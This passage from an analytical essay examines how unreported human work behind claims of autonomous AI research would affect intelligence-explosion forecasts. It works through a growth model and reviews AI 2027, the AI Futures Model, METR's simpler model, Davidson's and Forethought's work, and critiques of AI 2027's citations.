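Suppose a company's claims imply that f is 0.95, but an audit finds enough unreported human work to lower the estimate to 0.75. The table uses k = 0.6 and b = 0.5, so k/b is 1.2 and the threshold for f is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. It also assumes that A currently takes 12 months to double.

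| | Claimed f = 0.95 | Audited f = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| f × k/b | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| First doubling of A | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.4 months | 12.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 7.8 months | 16.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 8.1 years | 11.7 years |

Progress speeds up in one forecast and slows down in the other, but the two would be hard to tell apart for the first few years because both values of f are close to the threshold.

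Progress can accelerate sharply when k/b is further above the threshold. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that, after AI took over all AI research, progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years if k/b were between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks.

### When an audit would change the forecast

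Lowering f from 0.95 to 0.75 reverses the forecast only if k/b is between 1.05 and 1.33. Progress accelerates at both values of f if k/b is higher, and slows at both if it is lower. Researchers estimate k/b by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several central estimates, including a new one. The last column below gives the f that each would require.

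| Data behind the estimate | k/b | f needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Impossible |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 0.53 |

Three of the five estimates are in the range where the audit would reverse the forecast, but each estimate is very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden's estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, progress would slow even with full automation, while at 3.6 it would accelerate with f as low as 0.28. A forecaster who used this growth model would therefore gain at least as much from a better estimate of k/b as from an audit.

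### What the equations leave out

The equations leave out the computing power that experiments need. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, because extra AI researchers would then have too few chips to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. The equations also omit limits on data and the months a large training run takes.

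No benchmark measures f directly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses a similar growth model, in which the corresponding exponent is the share of research tasks that machines can do. This follows from assuming that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a lack of work on others. With f = 0.75, for example, 16 times as much AI labour produces 8 times the research input with the same number of people. The share of code that AI writes and the share of tasks that it finishes unaided are different quantities from f. Even an audit that counted every human hour would give only a rough estimate of f.

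Finally, f is constant in the equations, although AI's share of research is rising. If the human share started at 25 per cent and halved every year, it would fall below the 17 per cent threshold in about seven months. The audit would then only delay the forecast acceleration by that long.

### Human tasks that AI labour cannot replace

Some research tasks may be impossible to replace with more of another kind of work. If people have to approve every experiment, for example, a million extra AI programmers won't help once the approvals fall behind. In the extreme case, research input depends only on how thinly people have to spread themselves over the tasks that remain:

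R = H / (1 − f)

The limit on research input is again the speed-up limit, which is 20 times with f fixed at 0.95 and 4 times with f fixed at 0.75. Once research input reaches that limit, progress slows as improvements get harder to find. The two values of f therefore no longer give opposite forecasts, though progress gets much further with 0.95.

Progress can still accelerate if the human share keeps shrinking. Suppose that 1 − f is proportional to A^(−m), so that a larger m means a faster fall in the human share as AI improves. Research input then grows in proportion to A^m, and the condition becomes

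m × k/b > 1

With k/b = 1.2, m has to exceed 0.83. Tadepalli derives a more general version, in which the 1 on the right becomes 1 − σ, where σ measures how easily one kind of task can make up for another, from 0 (not at all) up to 1. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, m only has to exceed about a third. AI labour also has to grow fast enough, which in the notation used here requires k/b > 1.

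The trend in the human share of the work now matters more than its level, so an audit's effect on a forecast depends on the pattern of human work it finds. Suppose A quadrupled between two dates.

| | Human share at first | Human share later | m | m × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 20% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Audit finds four times... as much human work as claimed at the later date only | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
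| Audit doubles both figures | 40% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Audit adds 20 points to both | 40% | 25% | 0.34 | 0.41 |

If people help by the same multiple at both dates, the forecast doesn't change. If they do a constant 20 per cent of the work and nobody reports it, the human share appears to fall much more steeply than it does, and the forecast reverses. Steering and selection could easily follow the second pattern, because someone has to read the drafts however good the system becomes at writing them.

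Tadepalli estimates the trend from METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The central estimate for the left side of the human-task condition, divided by 1 − σ, is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The equivalent figure for the growth of AI labour is 1.07, barely above the threshold. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

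METR's tests run without a person steering, so hidden human help has little effect on this result. Even if such help accounted for a quarter of the growth in time horizons, the figure of 3.45 would fall only to 2.6. Human help would have to account for 71 per cent of the growth to bring the figure down to 1.

Tadepalli also measures how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if researchers knew each input exactly.

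| Input | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research effort | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths | 2% |
| How easily tasks replace one another | 2% |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | About 0% |

The last figure is so low partly because Tadepalli assumes a narrow range for horizon growth. That range covers errors in measuring the trend, but not the possibility that task length is a poor guide to what AI can automate. The agents in the shadow evaluations lacked judgement about what to try. If that judgement improves more slowly than time horizons, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

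### Human work that people do only once

An audit can also make a forecast too pessimistic by treating one-off work as if people had to repeat it for each result. Suppose a result takes 100 hours of work, of which people spend 5 on steering and 20 on a code base that they can reuse. In the table, f is AI's share of the hours.

| Results from the same code base | Human hours per result | f | f × 1.2 |
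|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

The forecast is for progress to accelerate from the second result onwards. If people had spent the 20 hours reading drafts instead, f would stay at 0.75 however many results the system produced. If an auditor reports only the total of 25 hours, forecasters cannot tell these cases apart.

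One-off work can still limit takeoff speed if each new generation of AI needs a new scaffold. If engineers always took three months to build one, and the new AI was of little use until they finished, each generation would take at least three months. This limit would disappear if AI could write its own scaffolds.

### Where published forecasts get their numbers

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since replaced its supplement on takeoff speed, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), with the *AI Futures Model* (2025, updated 2026). METR has published an alternative, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Older work includes Tom Davidson's compute-centred model and research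 on a software intelligence explosion by Davidson and others at Forethought, a research organisation.

| Forecast | Input that claims of autonomy could change | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff Forecast* | How much future AI speeds up research | 5 to 2,000 times, depending on the milestone | Judgement and surveys of AI researchers |
| AI Futures Model, 2026 update | How much AI speeds up coding now | 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | Staff surveys, an experiment and a private estimate |
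| METR's simpler model | Share of research tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25 to 50% | Educated guesses |
| Davidson's compute-centred model | Share of tasks automated at each level of AI | Rises from 20 to 100% | A forecast anchored to the computing power of the human brain |
| Forethought's work | None, because it starts from full automation | 100% | Assumption |

None of these values comes from a claim that an AI wrote a paper by itself, so exposing the human work behind such a paper would barely affect any of the forecasts. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Sakana's workshop paper, but only as "an early proof of concept". They base their case for a possible explosion mainly on historical estimates of k/b.

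### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people with a fixed supply of computing power would need to reach each milestone without AI's help. They then divide that time by how much AI would speed up the work, letting the speed-up grow between milestones.

| Step | Time for people alone (median) | Speed-up at start and end |
|---|---|---|
| From a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 times |
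| From there to a superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| From there to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

The forecast compresses more than a century of human research into about a year. Halving every speed-up would double the time for each step, so the median would rise to about two years. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives 0.3 years, and the combined estimate of four outside forecasters is 0.55 years.

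Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast already allows for a large human role at its first milestone, the superhuman coder. They suppose that this system would speed up coding about 100 times but research only 5 times, because people would still choose and interpret the experiments. The forecast's weakness is that it estimates speed-ups for systems that don't exist yet. Its estimate of a 25-fold speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher comes mostly from asking researchers about hypothetical scenarios, and according to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

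Changing these numbers would not automatically have changed the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the takeoff forecast helped set the spacing between milestones but was otherwise mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Moving the scenario's dates would have taken too much rewriting.

### The AI Futures Project's later forecasts

The project's own revisions are the best published evidence of how much takeoff forecasts depend on estimates of automation. With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 version moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The earlier calculation ignored diminishing returns and used higher speed-ups for the intervening years, partly because of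 a bug.

That change affects when takeoff starts. The speed of takeoff depends most on *research taste*, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's effect on research takes less time than the one before, even without more computing power or better coding. This happens in 38 per cent of the project's simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

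Scaffolding inflation could seriously distort an estimate of taste, because people use taste when they choose among a system's ideas and drafts. A forecaster who judged a model's taste by Sakana's accepted paper would credit the model with the team's choices. The project instead estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. Lifland later raised his estimate slightly because of a forthcoming evaluation of taste by P-Zero Research.

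In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project preferred to use the current coding speed-up to forecast when coding will be fully automated. The simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until coding is 20 times as fast. The table uses Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling and shows how the date depends on which evidence a forecaster trusts.

| Evidence | Current speed-up | Months until 20 times |
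|---|---|---|
| Top of the range in a METR experiment | 1.2 | 33 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 2 | 21 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 13 |

The 20-month gap between the first and last rows is larger than most of the AI Futures Project's recent revisions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028. Anthropic's staff may well overstate the speed-up, while METR thinks its experiment understated it because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

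The trend is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggest the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and the project argues that a constant bias among staff wouldn't explain such a rise. But the first figure is a median from 30 especially heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the growth could come from the change of sample and method. Kokotajlo partly allows for such problems by assuming a doubling time of five months, whereas the surveys alone imply about two.

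These surveys ask how much faster people work with AI, so they don't treat human steering as the AI's work. The main risk is that people misjudge their own speed.

Other inputs can affect the forecast far more. METR reports that one setting in the December version, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

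### METR's simpler forecast

METR's version has 8 inputs instead of 33. It treats human tasks as strict bottlenecks and keeps automation below 100 per cent, yet its median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032. The human share of the work can therefore remain a bottleneck throughout and still shrink fast enough to allow very rapid progress.

In METR's simulations, AI could do between 25 and 50 per cent of tasks in January 2026. METR's figures imply that going from 25 to 50 per cent takes 5 to 100 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). METR puts the growth of effective compute at about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. At that rate, a forecast that assumed 50 per cent when the true share was 25 per cent would be 8 to 22 months too early.

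In METR's sensitivity analysis, the two inputs with the largest effects are others: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much AI has to improve to automate more tasks. METR intends the forecast to estimate when automation will happen, and warns that takeoff afterwards could be faster if AI develops superhuman research taste.

### Davidson's and Forethought's work

In the AI Futures Project's account, Davidson's compute-centred model divides AI research and hardware development into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20 per cent of them to automating all of them. A smaller gap means a faster takeoff. A claim of autonomous research could persuade a forecaster that AI is already well past 20 per cent and that the remaining gap is therefore small. With Davidson's original settings, the model forecast human-level AI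 in 2040. With more recent data on computing power and software progress, the forecast is the late 2020s or early 2030s. This revision did not depend on evidence about papers produced autonomously by AI.

Forethought's research on a software intelligence explosion is mostly about what would happen after full automation, when f is 1 and the outcome depends only on whether k/b exceeds 1. Hidden human work in today's systems doesn't affect that condition, but it does affect how soon full automation is likely to arrive. A reader who accepts Forethought's conclusion but overestimates current autonomy will expect an explosion too early.

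### Does AI 2027 overstate its sources?

Oscar Davies argues that the AI 2027 scenario repeatedly cites research that doesn't support it. One example appears in *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports, Part 3*. The scenario describes a fictional future system with the research taste of a company scientist at the 25th percentile, and cites a study in which experts judged a language model's research ideas more novel but less feasible than people's. Davies objects that the study tested only ideas, not finished projects, and that the model could not reliably pick out its best ones. All but 200 of its 4,000 ideas were duplicates.

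According to Davies, the study is good evidence that a 2024 model could propose ideas that experts found interesting. It can't establish that a later model will match a professional scientist's taste, and its findings on duplicates and selection suggest that people still had to do some of the work. Whether the citation is misleading depends on which of these claims it was meant to support.

Davies's other example in *the ai 2027 report is not backed up by evidence* is a paper that tested a training method on five simple algorithmic tasks. AI 2027 links to it from a sentence about "minor successes" in self-improvement for general intelligence. A commenter replied that the link supports only that sentence, not the scenario's later prediction that the method will work on subjective tasks. The commenter is right about where the link appears, but Davies has a fair point that five narrow tasks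 are weak evidence about general intelligence. The AI 2027 team does not appear to have replied.

The takeoff forecast takes no numbers from either source, so removing both citations from the scenario would not change Kokotajlo and Lifland's speed-ups of 5 and 25.
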